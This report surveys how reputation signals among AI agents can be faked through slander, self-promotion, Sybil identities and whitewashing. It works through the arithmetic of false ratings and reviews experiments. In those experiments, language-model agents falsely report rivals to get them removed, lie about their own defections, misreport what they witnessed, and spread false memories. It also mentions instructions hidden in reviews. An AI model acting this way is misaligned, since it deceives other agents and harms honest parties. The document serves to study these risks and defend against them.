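# Manipulation of reputation signals among AI agents through false gossip and fake identities

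## What a reputation signal is and where it can be falsified

AI agents are software systems, now usually run by a language model, that act for someone and deal with other agents, often strangers. To decide whether to trust a stranger, an agent can consult reputation signals, which are ratings, reviews, messages, credentials and public registry entries that describe the stranger's past behavior. Anyone who would profit from misplaced trust has a reason to falsify these signals, and people did so on auction sites and file-sharing networks long before agents ran on language models.

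Suppose a company sends a buying agent to find a translation service. Two seller agents offer the same service at the same price, and the buying agent has never dealt with either, so it must rely on ratings from past customers. Ten customers have rated each seller. The honest seller has eight good ratings and two bad ones, and the dishonest seller has two good and eight bad, so the buying agent correctly picks the honest one. But the dishonest seller's operator, the person or organisation that controls it, wants the sale and could win it in several ways without improving the translations.

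Agents already buy many services, mostly for tiny sums. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 157 days of payments on 16 blockchains and counted 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. Sums this small are not worth suing over. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) made the same point about early e-commerce, where legal action often cost more than the contract was worth. An agent deciding whether to deal with another agent, its counterpart, therefore has to rely on the counterpart's record instead of the courts.

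### Why strangers need reputations

Two parties who expect to meet again can keep each other honest, because a cheated buyer can take its business elsewhere. The theory of cooperation calls this direct reciprocity, and it fails when partners rarely meet twice. Indirect reciprocity covers those cases, because an agent treats strangers well when third parties will hear about it and treat that agent well in turn. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) describes this as "I help you and somebody else helps me".

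In their model any two players meet at most once, so a victim can never punish a cheat in person. Victims could stop cooperating with everybody, but the punishment would take many rounds to reach the cheat and would hurt many innocent players on the way. The whole population could stop cooperating at the first offence, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone. To direct punishment at the cheat, the other players need to know who did what.

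A population that works this way needs two rules, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* calls an assessment rule (how conduct changes a reputation) and an action rule (how to treat someone with a given reputation). The assessment rule is hard to get right even when every witness tells the truth. Under the simplest version, any agent that refuses to help gets a bad mark, even if it refused a known cheat. Nowak and Sigmund's remedy is to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones, but that requires information about the partner's past partners, their past partners, and so on.

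Under the simple rule, a false story about an honest agent can also harm an agent that believes it. If the second agent refuses to deal with the first because of the story, it gets a bad mark too, even though it refused in good faith.

### Five steps from conduct to decision

A reputation signal passes through five steps. First, the counterpart has an identity to which a history can attach. Second, an agent observes the counterpart's conduct, and third, that agent makes a report. Fourth, a program or person combines the reports into a reputation score, a number used to predict the counterpart's conduct. Fifth, the agent with a choice to make uses the score or the reports themselves to decide.

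*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) divides the middle of this path differently, into formulation (which inputs count and how they should be combined), calculation (the algorithm that combines them) and dissemination (how scores reach those who need them). It sorts attacks into five classes: self-promotion, whitewashing, slander, orchestrated attacks that combine several of these, and denial of service. All but denial of service mainly target the formulation, so a secure network and a bug-free algorithm offer only limited protection.

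A reputation signal can be falsified through the identity it is attached to, which may be a name, an account or a cryptographic key. Whitewashing means discarding an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Sybil identities are several identities that appear independent but belong to one operator, and they are harmless until the operator uses them to multiply false reports. Both tactics depend on how easily new identities can be created. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that in an open network where an identity is a public key, creating one is essentially free.

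Colluding identities can manipulate even observation, which looks like the hardest step to fake because it is first-hand evidence from an agent's own dealings. A system can demand cryptographic proof that a deal took place before it accepts a report about it. But as Hoffman and colleagues explain, colluders, whether they are one operator's identities or those of several operators who have agreed to cooperate, can do real business with one another, and every such deal yields a valid proof and a glowing report. They can also generate deals faster than ordinary participants do, so their reputations grow faster. Researchers observed this pattern in Maze, a file-sharing system.

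A report is any statement about a counterpart's past conduct, whether a rating, a review or a message. The agent that makes it is the witness. Gossip consists of reports about a third agent that agents pass to each other in free text. Slander, or bad-mouthing, consists of false negative reports about an honest agent. Self-promotion, or ballot stuffing, consists of false positive reports that an operator arranges for its own agent. According to Hoffman and colleagues, a lone slanderer usually achieves little, so slander tends to come from groups. In high-value markets, though, even a small amount of negative feedback can badly hurt a seller.

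The way a designer chooses to aggregate reports determines which lies the system is exposed to. A system that counts only praise is immune to slander, but honest agents then can't warn others about a self-promoter. Counting only complaints gives a newcomer the same score as a veteran with a spotless record, which helps whitewashers. Most designers will want to count both, and must then decide how much weight to give complaints. Too little lets a cheat carry on for longer, while too much lets a small gang ruin an honest agent's reputation. Hoffman and colleagues note that when gang members behave well in every other respect, their slander of a single victim may look just like complaints from customers the victim really did cheat.

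The survey's three parts do not include the decision itself, which belongs to whoever uses the score. Denial of service still affects that decision by stopping a system from computing or delivering scores. An automated buyer that must choose right away then has no way to know that a seller's record is terrible.

### The arithmetic of a false record

The Beta reputation score of Jøsang and Ismail makes it easy to see how much a given lie buys. It needs only two totals:

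score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It assumes that each deal is like a coin toss with an unknown chance of going well, and that every possible chance is equally likely before any reports arrive. Updating on the reports gives a curve called a beta distribution, and the fraction above is its mean. This is equivalent to starting every agent with one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so an agent with no history scores a neutral 0.50, and one with a short record stays fairly close to that.

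To combine reports from many witnesses, Jøsang and Ismail simply add them up. They state the condition for doing so, which is that the reports must be independent, so that no opinion counts more than once. Sybil identities break exactly this condition, and nothing in the two totals gives them away. (Jøsang and Ismail also offer optional extras that discount doubtful witnesses and let old reports fade. The figures below leave those out.)

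Here is what happens to the two translation sellers:

| Situation | Good reports | Bad reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest seller, true record | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Honest seller after ten false complaints (slander) | 8 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Dishonest seller, true record | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Dishonest seller after twenty false praises (self-promotion) | 22 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Dishonest seller under a fresh identity (whitewashing) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

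Sybil identities and collusion have no row of their own because they supply the false reports in the other rows. Ten complaints give the same 0.41 whether they come from ten Sybil identities, ten conspiring competitors, or customers with a real grievance.

Twenty false praises leave the dishonest seller just short of its rival, and it needs 25 to get past 0.75. With slander alone, it also needs 25 false complaints to push the honest seller below 0.25. Mixing the two takes only 13 false reports, because six of each bring both sellers to exactly 0.50 and one more of either kind puts the dishonest seller ahead. If the dishonest seller whitewashes first by returning as a newcomer at 0.50, it needs only seven false complaints, which take the honest seller down to 0.47. This combination is an orchestrated attack in the survey's sense.

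An operator can also calculate how false reports would change a score. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* adopts Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works. Long records offer some protection. If a seller has 800 good and 200 bad reports, ten false complaints lower its score only from 0.80 to 0.79. But if identities are free, the attacker can create more of them and file more complaints.

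People can manipulate reputation signals without AI. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through.

### What changes when the parties are language models

An operator of language-model agents can fake a reputation without most of the accomplices a human fraudster would need, because the same program can run under many names. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) report in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or nearly ninety agents per person. Running ninety agents isn't fraud, but it would be a mistake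 to count them as ninety independent witnesses. Open registries invite this mistake because anyone may register an agent or submit a rating without permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that Sybil ratings, which come from multiple identities controlled by one party, were inflating scores in the agent registries built on the ERC-8004 standard.

Plausible text now also takes almost no effort to produce. Writing twenty fake reviews that don't sound alike is tedious for a person, and that tedium used to be a modest safeguard. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that the flexibility that lets a selling agent tailor its pitch to each buyer also lets it fabricate. Detail and variety of style are now poor evidence that a review describes a real deal, or that two reviews have different authors.

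The older literature gives less guidance on reputation systems in which language models read the reports. The Beta score takes numbers as input, so a witness's phrasing can't affect it. A language-model agent that reads reports as text may respond to their phrasing, and in the worst case it may treat a sentence inside a report as an instruction to follow. A well-written review can mislead people too, but a command hidden in one can't take control of them. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents treat the output of remote tools as untrusted and remove or quarantine anything that resembles an instruction. An attacker who gets past such a filter can influence the agent's decision directly through the wording of a report, without changing the score.

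Designers could close that route by reducing every report to a number, but this can reduce cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced free-text gossip among language-model agents with a bare positive or negative signal. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no shared convention for what the signal meant. Even with a shared convention, several models did worse than with gossip.

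### Will agents lie, and will other agents believe them?

These are separate questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

An operator can order an agent to lie, so it is more interesting to test whether agents falsify reports unasked. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) did this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* by placing agents in three simulated settings where each agent could report others for breaking the rules, and any report immediately removed its target. Half the agents ran on a model trained on harmful but unrelated material, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The other half ran on the same model trained instead on good advice and secure code. Nobody told either half to misuse the reports.

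In two of the settings, a simulated social-media marketing contest and a competition between chatbot services, a much larger share of the badly trained agents' reports were false. Honest agents disappeared nearly as fast as dishonest ones. Some of the badly trained agents wrote in their reasoning that a report would get rid of a competitor. In the third setting, a shared fishery, the same kind of agents reported mostly truthfully.

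Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives, with false reports appearing where agents stood to gain from them. A marketing agent benefits when any rival is removed, whether or not that rival is guilty. In a fishery, heavy fishing by others shrinks the stock for everyone, so an accurate complaint already serves the witness's interest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* similarly describes fabrication by selling agents in online marketplaces as a systematic response to incentives, and instructions to be truthful as a brittle safeguard.

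Some agents will falsify reputations without being trained to slander. Ye and Steinhardt's experiment can't show how common such agents are elsewhere, because they deliberately made half their population bad. The well-trained half mostly reported honestly.

Whether agents believe false reports seems to depend a good deal on what else they know. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents to a donation game, in which agents choose whether to help partners they won't meet again. The colluders never helped anyone, praised each other and invented criticism of the rest. With most of the models tested, the regular agents still did better than the colluders, because the more capable agents compared the public gossip with their own experience and discounted the false reports.

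Reid and colleagues cite less encouraging experiments on debates between agents, in which a single persuasive adversary cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30% of the group to a false answer. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets for credence goods, which are services such as repairs where the customer can't tell, even afterwards, whether the work was necessary. Over repeated rounds, the selling agents got away with widespread fraud because the buying agents looked mostly at the price. The buying agents also sometimes made the opposite mistake and avoided sellers offering reasonable terms.

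The buying agent looking for a translator is in a weaker position than the agents in the donation game. Before its first deal, it has no experience of its own to check the reports against. If it relies on the score alone, it also can't use its skill at spotting lies, because the 0.41 it reads already includes the ten false complaints.

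## False gossip in cooperation experiments with language models

Studying how agents handle false reports in a real market is hard because nobody knows for certain which reports are false. Researchers therefore use small games in which they record every action. A well-known one is the donation game, in which two agents meet each round, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can cooperate by giving up an amount c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b, or defect by giving up nothing and providing nothing.

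In the version that Zhu and colleagues used, no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never donate back to its donor. Instead, each donor becomes a recipient in its next round, with a different partner. If everyone cooperates, each agent gains b − c over every two rounds. Any single donor could still save c by defecting, but whether it benefits overall depends on which agents learn of the defection.

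### When gossip makes cooperation pay

If only the recipient finds out, defecting is always the better choice, since the recipient can never act on what it knows. Defecting is also best if the agents know when the game will end. The last donor has no later rounds to consider, so it defects whatever its reputation. The donor before it then gains nothing from a good reputation either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

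Public gossip in an open-ended game changes the calculation. After each round the recipient, now acting as a witness, broadcasts a message about the donor to everybody. Suppose that all witnesses tell the truth, and that donors help only those recipients whom nobody has ever reported for defecting. A donor that cooperates pays c now, receives b in its next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. Agents care somewhat less about later payoffs, so each round of delay multiplies a payoff by a discount factor γ (a γ of 0.99 means that a payoff loses 1% of its value per round). The stream of payoffs is worth

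−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

A donor that defects saves c once and gets nothing afterward, so its total payoff is zero. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when γb ≥ c, or equivalently, γ ≥ c/b.

Zhu and colleagues prove that universal cooperation is an equilibrium under this condition, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. If donors ignore the gossip, or if all the witnesses lie, a good reputation brings no benefit, so an agent that cooperates alone loses c.

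In the proof, a witness's future payoff depends on what others report about it, and its own reports don't affect that. It therefore gains nothing by lying, which is enough for the proof, but it gains nothing by being honest either. Any outside reason to lie would make lying the better choice, for example if the witness's operator wanted other agents to shun a rival.

### How many false reports cooperation can survive

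Donors in the proof never forgive, so one false accusation would permanently exclude an honest agent. A more forgiving rule lets us calculate how much lying there can be before cooperation breaks down. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the experiments.

Suppose that only the latest report about an agent sets its standing, and that donors help recipients in good standing. Witnesses slander a donor that cooperated with probability e, and they praise a donor that defected with probability d. A donor that cooperates will then be in good standing next round with probability 1 − e, while one that defects will be in good standing with probability d. Cooperating raises its chance of receiving b by the difference between the two, so it pays only when

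γ × b × (1 − e − d) ≥ c

With b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 0.99, cooperation is worthwhile only if the shares of false reports about cooperators and about defectors add up to at most 0.495. It is therefore no longer worthwhile when a quarter of the reports about each group are false. With b = 5, the limit rises to almost 0.80.

In this formula, a witness that falsely praises cheaters weakens the reason to cooperate as much as one that smears honest agents. The limit on lying depends heavily on the stakes. Cooperation can survive a great deal of lying when help gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up, so an experiment with those payoffs isn't a very demanding test.

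### Cooperation with and without gossip

Zhu and colleagues used the same payoffs (b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.99) to test whether language models would reach the cooperative equilibrium. Their framework was called ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network). Nine agents played 36 rounds, although their prompts said the game would continue indefinitely. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so each was a donor only four times.

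Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a public message of under 150 words. The message goes into a permanent log, which every agent can read alongside its own memories before it acts. The prompts describe each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. They tell the recipient to pick the tone and message that will serve its own long-run payoff, but they don't tell it to be truthful.

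The experiment covered eight models from 2024 and 2025. Zhu and colleagues class four as chat models and four as reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the donor cooperated, averaged over five runs, except in the column on honest self-reports, which gives the percentage of rounds in which donors truthfully reported their own action.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip plus self-reports | Honest self-reports | 0/1 signals, agreed meaning | 0/1 signals, no agreed meaning |
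|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 94 | 97 | 99 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 22 | 49 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-4o Mini (chat) | 36 | 99 | 92 | 91 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat (chat) | 0 | 94 | 73 | 88 | 100 | 87 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (chat) | 0 | 94 | 15 | 15 | 81 | 10 |
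| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (chat) | 8 | 60 | 71 | 90 | 47 | 26 |

Gossip increased cooperation: six of the eight models never cooperated without it, and all eight cooperated most of the time with it. But the weaker models' results varied widely. The standard errors for Qwen3 and Gemini Flash-Lite are 24 and 22 percentage points, which suggests that some runs settled into cooperation and others into defection. Small changes to the set-up also had large effects on these models. When the agents could no longer keep written reflections on earlier rounds, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating entirely, while Gemini Flash-Lite's cooperation rate rose to 98%.

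A high cooperation rate doesn't always mean that a model is considering reputations. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 96% of rounds even when its prompt specified the final round in advance, and in 100% when the discount factor was 0.1, well below the 0.2 at which cooperation becomes worthwhile. It seems to cooperate by default. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner followed the theory much more closely. It never cooperated at a discount factor of 0.1, cooperated in 80% of rounds at 0.5, and always cooperated at 0.99.

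The benefit of gossip also varied between games. Zhu and colleagues ran a second game with five agents in which both partners choose at the same time whether to help the other. With gossip, LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated in only 17% of cases in this game, compared with 94% in the donation game. Gemini Flash-Lite cooperated in 23% of cases in the second game.

They also built a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to the search for a translator. Sellers choose between high and low quality, and buyers post public reviews. Reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99% when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, but only from 0% to 13% with GPT-4o Mini. Nobody planted false reviews in these runs, so they measure how much mostly honest gossip can help.

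### Lies that nobody asked for

Some witnesses in ALIGN misreported what they had seen, although nobody had told them to. In one case, a donor called Jack defected, and a witness running on Gemini Flash-Lite publicly thanked him for cooperating. In another, Jack cooperated, but a witness running on Qwen3 announced that he had defected and advised everyone to stop helping him until he showed he was willing to cooperate. The same witness added that reliable feedback is important for maintaining cooperation.

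It is hard to say whether these were lies or mistakes. A witness gains nothing from either under the rules of the game, which makes confusion at least as likely as strategy. For Jack the result is the same, since the false message stays in the log for the rest of the game. (False claims can also persist in the agents' own memories.)

Witnesses also often did not criticize the defections they saw. In the five-agent game, reasoning models used a negative tone for 42.6% of these defections, and chat models for 38.2%. The other messages weren't necessarily false, since a neutral message can still accurately report a defection, but a reader who relied on tone alone would miss more than half of the defections.

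Zhu and colleagues then let donors post reports about their own actions alongside the recipients' reports. Some models used these reports heavily to promote themselves. One Qwen3 agent reasoned in the first round that it should defect and claim to have cooperated. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but thought later readers might not know which report to believe. Qwen3's cooperation fell from 69% to zero, and its donors described their own conduct honestly only 36% of the time.

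LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation rate fell from 94% to 15%. Its honesty rate was also 15%, as would be expected if its agents always claimed to have cooperated. The cooperation rates of DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini hardly changed.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN generally still supports cooperation when donors can lie about themselves. That holds for five of the models, but the other three went from cooperating in most rounds to cooperating in fewer than a quarter. The paper also calls deception short-sighted because the models that lied earned less in the long run. Those earnings come from whole populations in which lying was common, so they show that everyone loses when most agents cheat, but leave open how one liar would do among honest agents, which is the case that would interest a dishonest operator.

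### Deliberate attackers

ALIGN's simplest adversary always defects and never says anything. The other agents criticized it and helped it less as its record of defections grew. This is a useful check that gossip works as a warning system, but it involves no false gossip, since every report about the silent defector could be true.

The test with two colluders is harder. The regular agents earned more than the colluders with most models, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN can resist coordinated malicious gossip in most settings. They attribute this to the agents checking gossip against experience.

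Agents in this game can cross-check gossip only indirectly. No pair meets twice, so an agent's own experience of a colluder comes too late to protect it from that colluder. But an agent that donated and then reads in the log that it defected knows that the witness lied, and can discount whatever that witness wrote about others. Formal rules for discounting unreliable witnesses exist, but ALIGN's agents had to work this out for themselves from a page of messages.

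This kind of check also depends on each agent reading the whole log, including the messages about itself. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that whole logs won't fit into prompts when populations are large, and suggest that an agent could instead retrieve only the messages about its current partner. But an agent that did only this would miss the lies about itself, which are the ones it is best able to recognize.

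### Why a payoff gap is weak evidence of robustness

Zhu and colleagues report the result of the colluder test as the regular agents' average payoff minus the colluders' average payoff. A positive difference means that slander didn't put the colluders ahead, but the slandered agents may still have been harmed.

An invented example shows how much damage the average payoff can hide. Seven honest agents each meet all the others once, with b = 5 and c = 1. If they all cooperate, each gives three times and receives three times, for a payoff of 12. Now suppose everybody believes slander about two of them, so nobody helps those two. The victims still donate to others and end up below zero, but the average for the seven only falls from 12 to about 8.6. If nobody helps the colluders either, they earn nothing, and the honest agents still lead them by about 8.6 on average, which looks healthy. A better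 measure would compare each victim's payoff with what it earns when nobody is slandering it.

There were also only two attackers. If they were among the usual nine agents, two of the eight possible witnesses to an honest agent's conduct were colluders, so about a quarter of the reports about that agent would be false. Only one of the eight possible witnesses to a colluder's conduct was the other colluder, so seven-eighths of the reports about it would be true and damning. Even an agent that believed every report would hear mostly good things about honest agents and mostly bad things about colluders. A slander rate of 0.25 is also far below 0.80, the rate at which cooperation stops being worthwhile by the formula above. So the regular agents could have done better than the attackers without detecting a single lie. The models may well have detected many lies, but the gap can't show that they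 did.

The colluders also made themselves conspicuous by defecting every time. The ALIGN experiments don't include the well-behaved slanderer that Hoffman and colleagues warned about, which would help everyone it met and lie only about its chosen victims. Honest witnesses would truthfully praise such an agent, and its good reputation would make its slander more credible.

Language models have absorbed assumptions about reputation and punishment from human writing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some of the cooperation among ALIGN's agents may also depend on these assumptions.

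Agents can learn to cooperate through reputation even without language. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such agents purely by trial and error. Each of the ten agents keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shares its scores with its neighbors. Training penalizes agents for straying from the average opinion of their neighbors, which helps a group agree on a norm but could also help a false score spread.

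### The value of words

The last two columns of the table give each model's results when witnesses could send only a 0 or a 1 instead of text. Without an agreed meaning for the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell to 20%. One o4-mini donor reasoned that such a signal couldn't earn it future help, so it might as well defect. When the prompt explained that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, cooperation rose back to 99%.

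Four models did as well or slightly better with the explained digits than they did with full messages. Free text therefore seems to help mainly models that struggle to coordinate, such as Qwen3. This may be because a message such as "this undermines trust" conveys both what happened and how readers are supposed to react.

These runs show that words help agents agree on a norm, but because there were no attackers, they don't show whether words make agents easier or harder to deceive. Either is possible, since a long message gives a careful reader more to check but also gives a skilled liar more ways to mislead.

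### How a listener judges private gossip

In ALIGN, a victim of slander can read what a witness wrote about it. Much gossip, however, is private, and its subject never hears it. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a system with private gossip, RepuNet, which they describe in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Its 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and their prompts described half of them as self-interested and half as altruistic. Each agent stores a short verbal description of the reputation of every agent it knows, along with a score from −1 to 1, and uses these to decide which connections to keep.

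Gossip in RepuNet takes several steps, and a language model makes the judgment at each one:

1. After an interaction, an agent decides whether it is pleased or annoyed enough to gossip about its partner.
2. It picks a listener from its network.
3. The listener summarizes what it heard and rates it on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible".
4. The listener updates its opinion of the agent under discussion. It may then cut its connection to that agent, and it also decides whether to pass the gossip on.

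The credibility rating is the system's main protection against lies. As a basis for the rating, the prompt gives the listener its own view of the gossiper's reputation and the share of all the gossip it has heard so far that it rated as uncredible.

Both clues are reasonable, but neither is evidence about the claim itself. An agent that has earned a good reputation by behaving well will tend to be believed when it lies about a rival. The second clue pools all gossip, so a few clumsy liars could make a listener more suspicious of everybody, including honest agents with a real warning. It also relies on the listener's earlier ratings, which may be wrong. A listener that has believed every lie so far will have rated all past gossip as credible, which gives it a reason to keep believing gossip.

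Ren and colleagues planted no false gossip in RepuNet's published experiments, so its effect on the system is untested there. Their results show that the system as a whole works when agents gossip as they please. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two partners is better off defecting whatever the other does, 93% of choices were cooperative with RepuNet and 9% without it.

Gossip contributed very little to cooperation in the experiments by Ren and colleagues. When they removed it but kept the reputations that agents formed from their own dealings, cooperation fell only from 93% to 90%. It fell by four points in an energy-saving program and by two in an investment game. These agents could meet the same partners again and drop the bad ones, so first-hand evidence was enough to sustain most of the cooperation. This is reassuring for agents with regular partners, but it is little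 evidence about an agent facing a stranger, which has only gossip to go on.

An automated analysis classed about 90% of the gossip messages in the energy-saving scenario as positive. If that is typical, false praise would be hard to spot because most other messages would also be positive. Slander would stand out more, but only a test with planted lies could show whether agents would doubt it or take it especially seriously.

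### When a true report misleads

Even an accurate report of an agent's justified refusal to help can damage the agent's reputation if readers hold the refusal against it. Language models differ on whether such a refusal should count against the agent.

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, asked 21 models to judge whether a donor was good or bad. Each of the 43,200 prompts included the recipient's reputation, either good or bad, and whether the donor had helped. When the recipient was good, all the models except Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, agreed that helping was good and refusing was bad.

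The disagreement was about recipients with a bad reputation. Theorists have named the four consistent ways to judge these cases, and Pires and colleagues simulated how much cooperation each would support. The population had 100 members, help was worth five times its cost, and all members agreed on each member's reputation.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is | Share of interactions with a donation |
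|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | about 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | about 75% |
| Image score | good | bad | about 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | about 24% |

Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing. They approved of anyone who helped, but differed in how often they excused a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image score, which condemns every refusal. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. Two others leaned towards shunning, and two more followed no consistent rule. Models from the same developer could differ widely, and in most families the newer versions excused justified refusals more often. Verdicts also changed with the wording of the prompt and the names of the people in it.

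The prompts in this study described people, and the simulation assumed that everybody adopts one model's verdicts. But agents that judge other agents face the same choice, and they may run on different models. A justified refusal could then count against an agent with some future partners but not others.

These norms also determine how far slander spreads. Suppose that witnesses slander a quarter of all donors at random and otherwise tell the truth, that donors refuse anyone in bad standing, and that everyone starts with a clean record. If readers excuse refusals to help agents in bad standing, about three-quarters of the agents are in good standing at any time. If readers condemn every refusal, a donor is in good standing after its turn only if it met a recipient in good standing and was not slandered. The share in good standing then drops to 75% after everyone has had one turn as donor,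 56% after two, 42% after three and 32% after four. By then, most of the agents in bad standing are there because of true reports that they refused to help. Donors could protect themselves by helping everyone, but then real cheats would get help too.

Excusing justified refusals works only if agents agree on who deserved to be refused, and slander that reaches only some of them destroys that agreement. When Pires and colleagues let each simulated agent hold private opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell from the highest of the models they compared to nearly zero. Cooperation held up better under Claude 3.5 Haiku's cruder norm, because a judge who condemns every refusal doesn't need to know anything about the recipient.

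Giving agents more background, so that they can see whether a refusal was justified, has shown little promise as a remedy so far. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, adding higher-order information about a partner's past made reputation slightly less effective. With or without that information, reputation worked significantly less well than letting the same partners play repeatedly. The models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

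## How false reports spread and persist among agents

The agents in ALIGN could read every message in the witness's own words and check it against their own experience. In other systems, agents pass gossip along secondhand. Suppose a rival falsely tells one agent that a translation service leaked a client's contract. The listener may believe the story, save it to memory in different words, and repeat it to agents that have never heard of the rival. A buying agent may later hear it from five agents and conclude that so many witnesses can't all be wrong.

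Researchers have tested each step of this path, but they have mostly used false claims about things, such as where an object is or whether a product exists, rather than false claims about other agents.

### Whether the first listener believes it

In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) told the same lie to listeners that differed only in how much they trusted the speaker. The listeners were five programs with fixed rules, not language models, that drew water and hauled ore in a simulated mining settlement. The speaker was an outside adviser called the oracle, and the experimenters set a number for how much the listeners trusted it.

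The experiment had 21 runs, three in each of seven arms. One arm had no oracle, and three had an oracle but no planted lie. In the other three arms, every inhabitant simultaneously received the same false message about a batch of material that had never existed. With trust set at +0.6, all five inhabitants stored the claim and together made 837 to 961 futile attempts per run to act on it. Inhabitants with no trust check made about as many (884 to 992). With trust set at −0.5, inhabitants rejected the message each time and made no futile attempts.

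The inhabitants stored the claim with a trust weight of 0.6 in one arm and 0.8 in the other, but the rules that chose their actions used neither the weight nor the source. The rules also didn't take failed attempts into account, so the inhabitants kept trying for a whole simulated week. A language model might have given up much sooner. In a separate test involving work that another inhabitant had reserved, a language model stopped after one to three refusals, while the rule-based programs tried about forty times.

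Distrust also looks less harmful in this experiment than it would be in practice. The oracle volunteered no true claims in the runs without a planted lie, so the distrustful inhabitants never missed anything useful. An agent that rejects everything a source tells it will also miss that source's true warnings.

### What memory does to a rumor

Many language-model agents use memory software that rewrites conversations as short stored facts. Kwon (2026) found in *Manufactured Confidence* that this rewriting can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement, which the agent later acts on as if someone had verified it. In tests about access permissions, agents with such memories granted every request that exceeded the requester's clearance. A rumor such as "I heard they may have leaked something" could likewise be stored as "the service leaked a client's contract in March".

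Kwon's agents responded to the wording of a memory, not its source. They treated claims the same way whether they had a named source, no source or a forged label citing an official record, but they discounted claims that were still hedged. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that a claimed source did change how much weight models gave a message, even when nothing authenticated the source. An agent may therefore ignore a source label or believe a false one.

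Two obvious fixes failed in Kwon's tests. The agents ignored a tag that marked a memory as unverified. When instructed not to trust the memory, they escalated even correct memories for review, which was safe only because they no longer made any decisions themselves. Keeping the original tentative wording worked better, as did adding one redundant source.

Models also differ in how long they keep a false memory. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) tested 13 models on false memories that other agents had talked them into. It measured how often answers shifted away from the truth, and GPT-5's rate fell from 31% in the short term to under 2% in the long term. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen3 models tended to keep believing the false memories.

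### Why honest agents repeat a lie

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, used 120 short stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each saw part of a story. None could tell alone where the object ended up, but their combined observations settled it. In one story, a turnip goes from a pantry to a box, then into a bottle, and finally back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move. In the honest version Hannah reports it truthfully, and in the deceptive version she adds that the turnip then went back into the bottle. (In other stories the liar made no false claim about a move but, for example, passed off an old message as a new one.)

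In each run, all five agents used the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Grok 4.5). They exchanged testimony, discussed it for three rounds, and privately recorded where they thought the object was. Yan and colleagues left out the agent in Hannah's role and checked whether at least three of the other four agreed.

| Outcome after three rounds | Honest runs | Runs with one liar |
|---|---|---|
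| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No consensus | 22.5% | 42.2% |

Most of the harm occurred before the agents discussed the testimony. About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities was already present once they had read it. Discussion then mainly turned undecided groups into wrong ones. The other agents cited the honest witness's account about as often as the lie, but they endorsed the lie in 71% of their statements and the honest account in only 25%.

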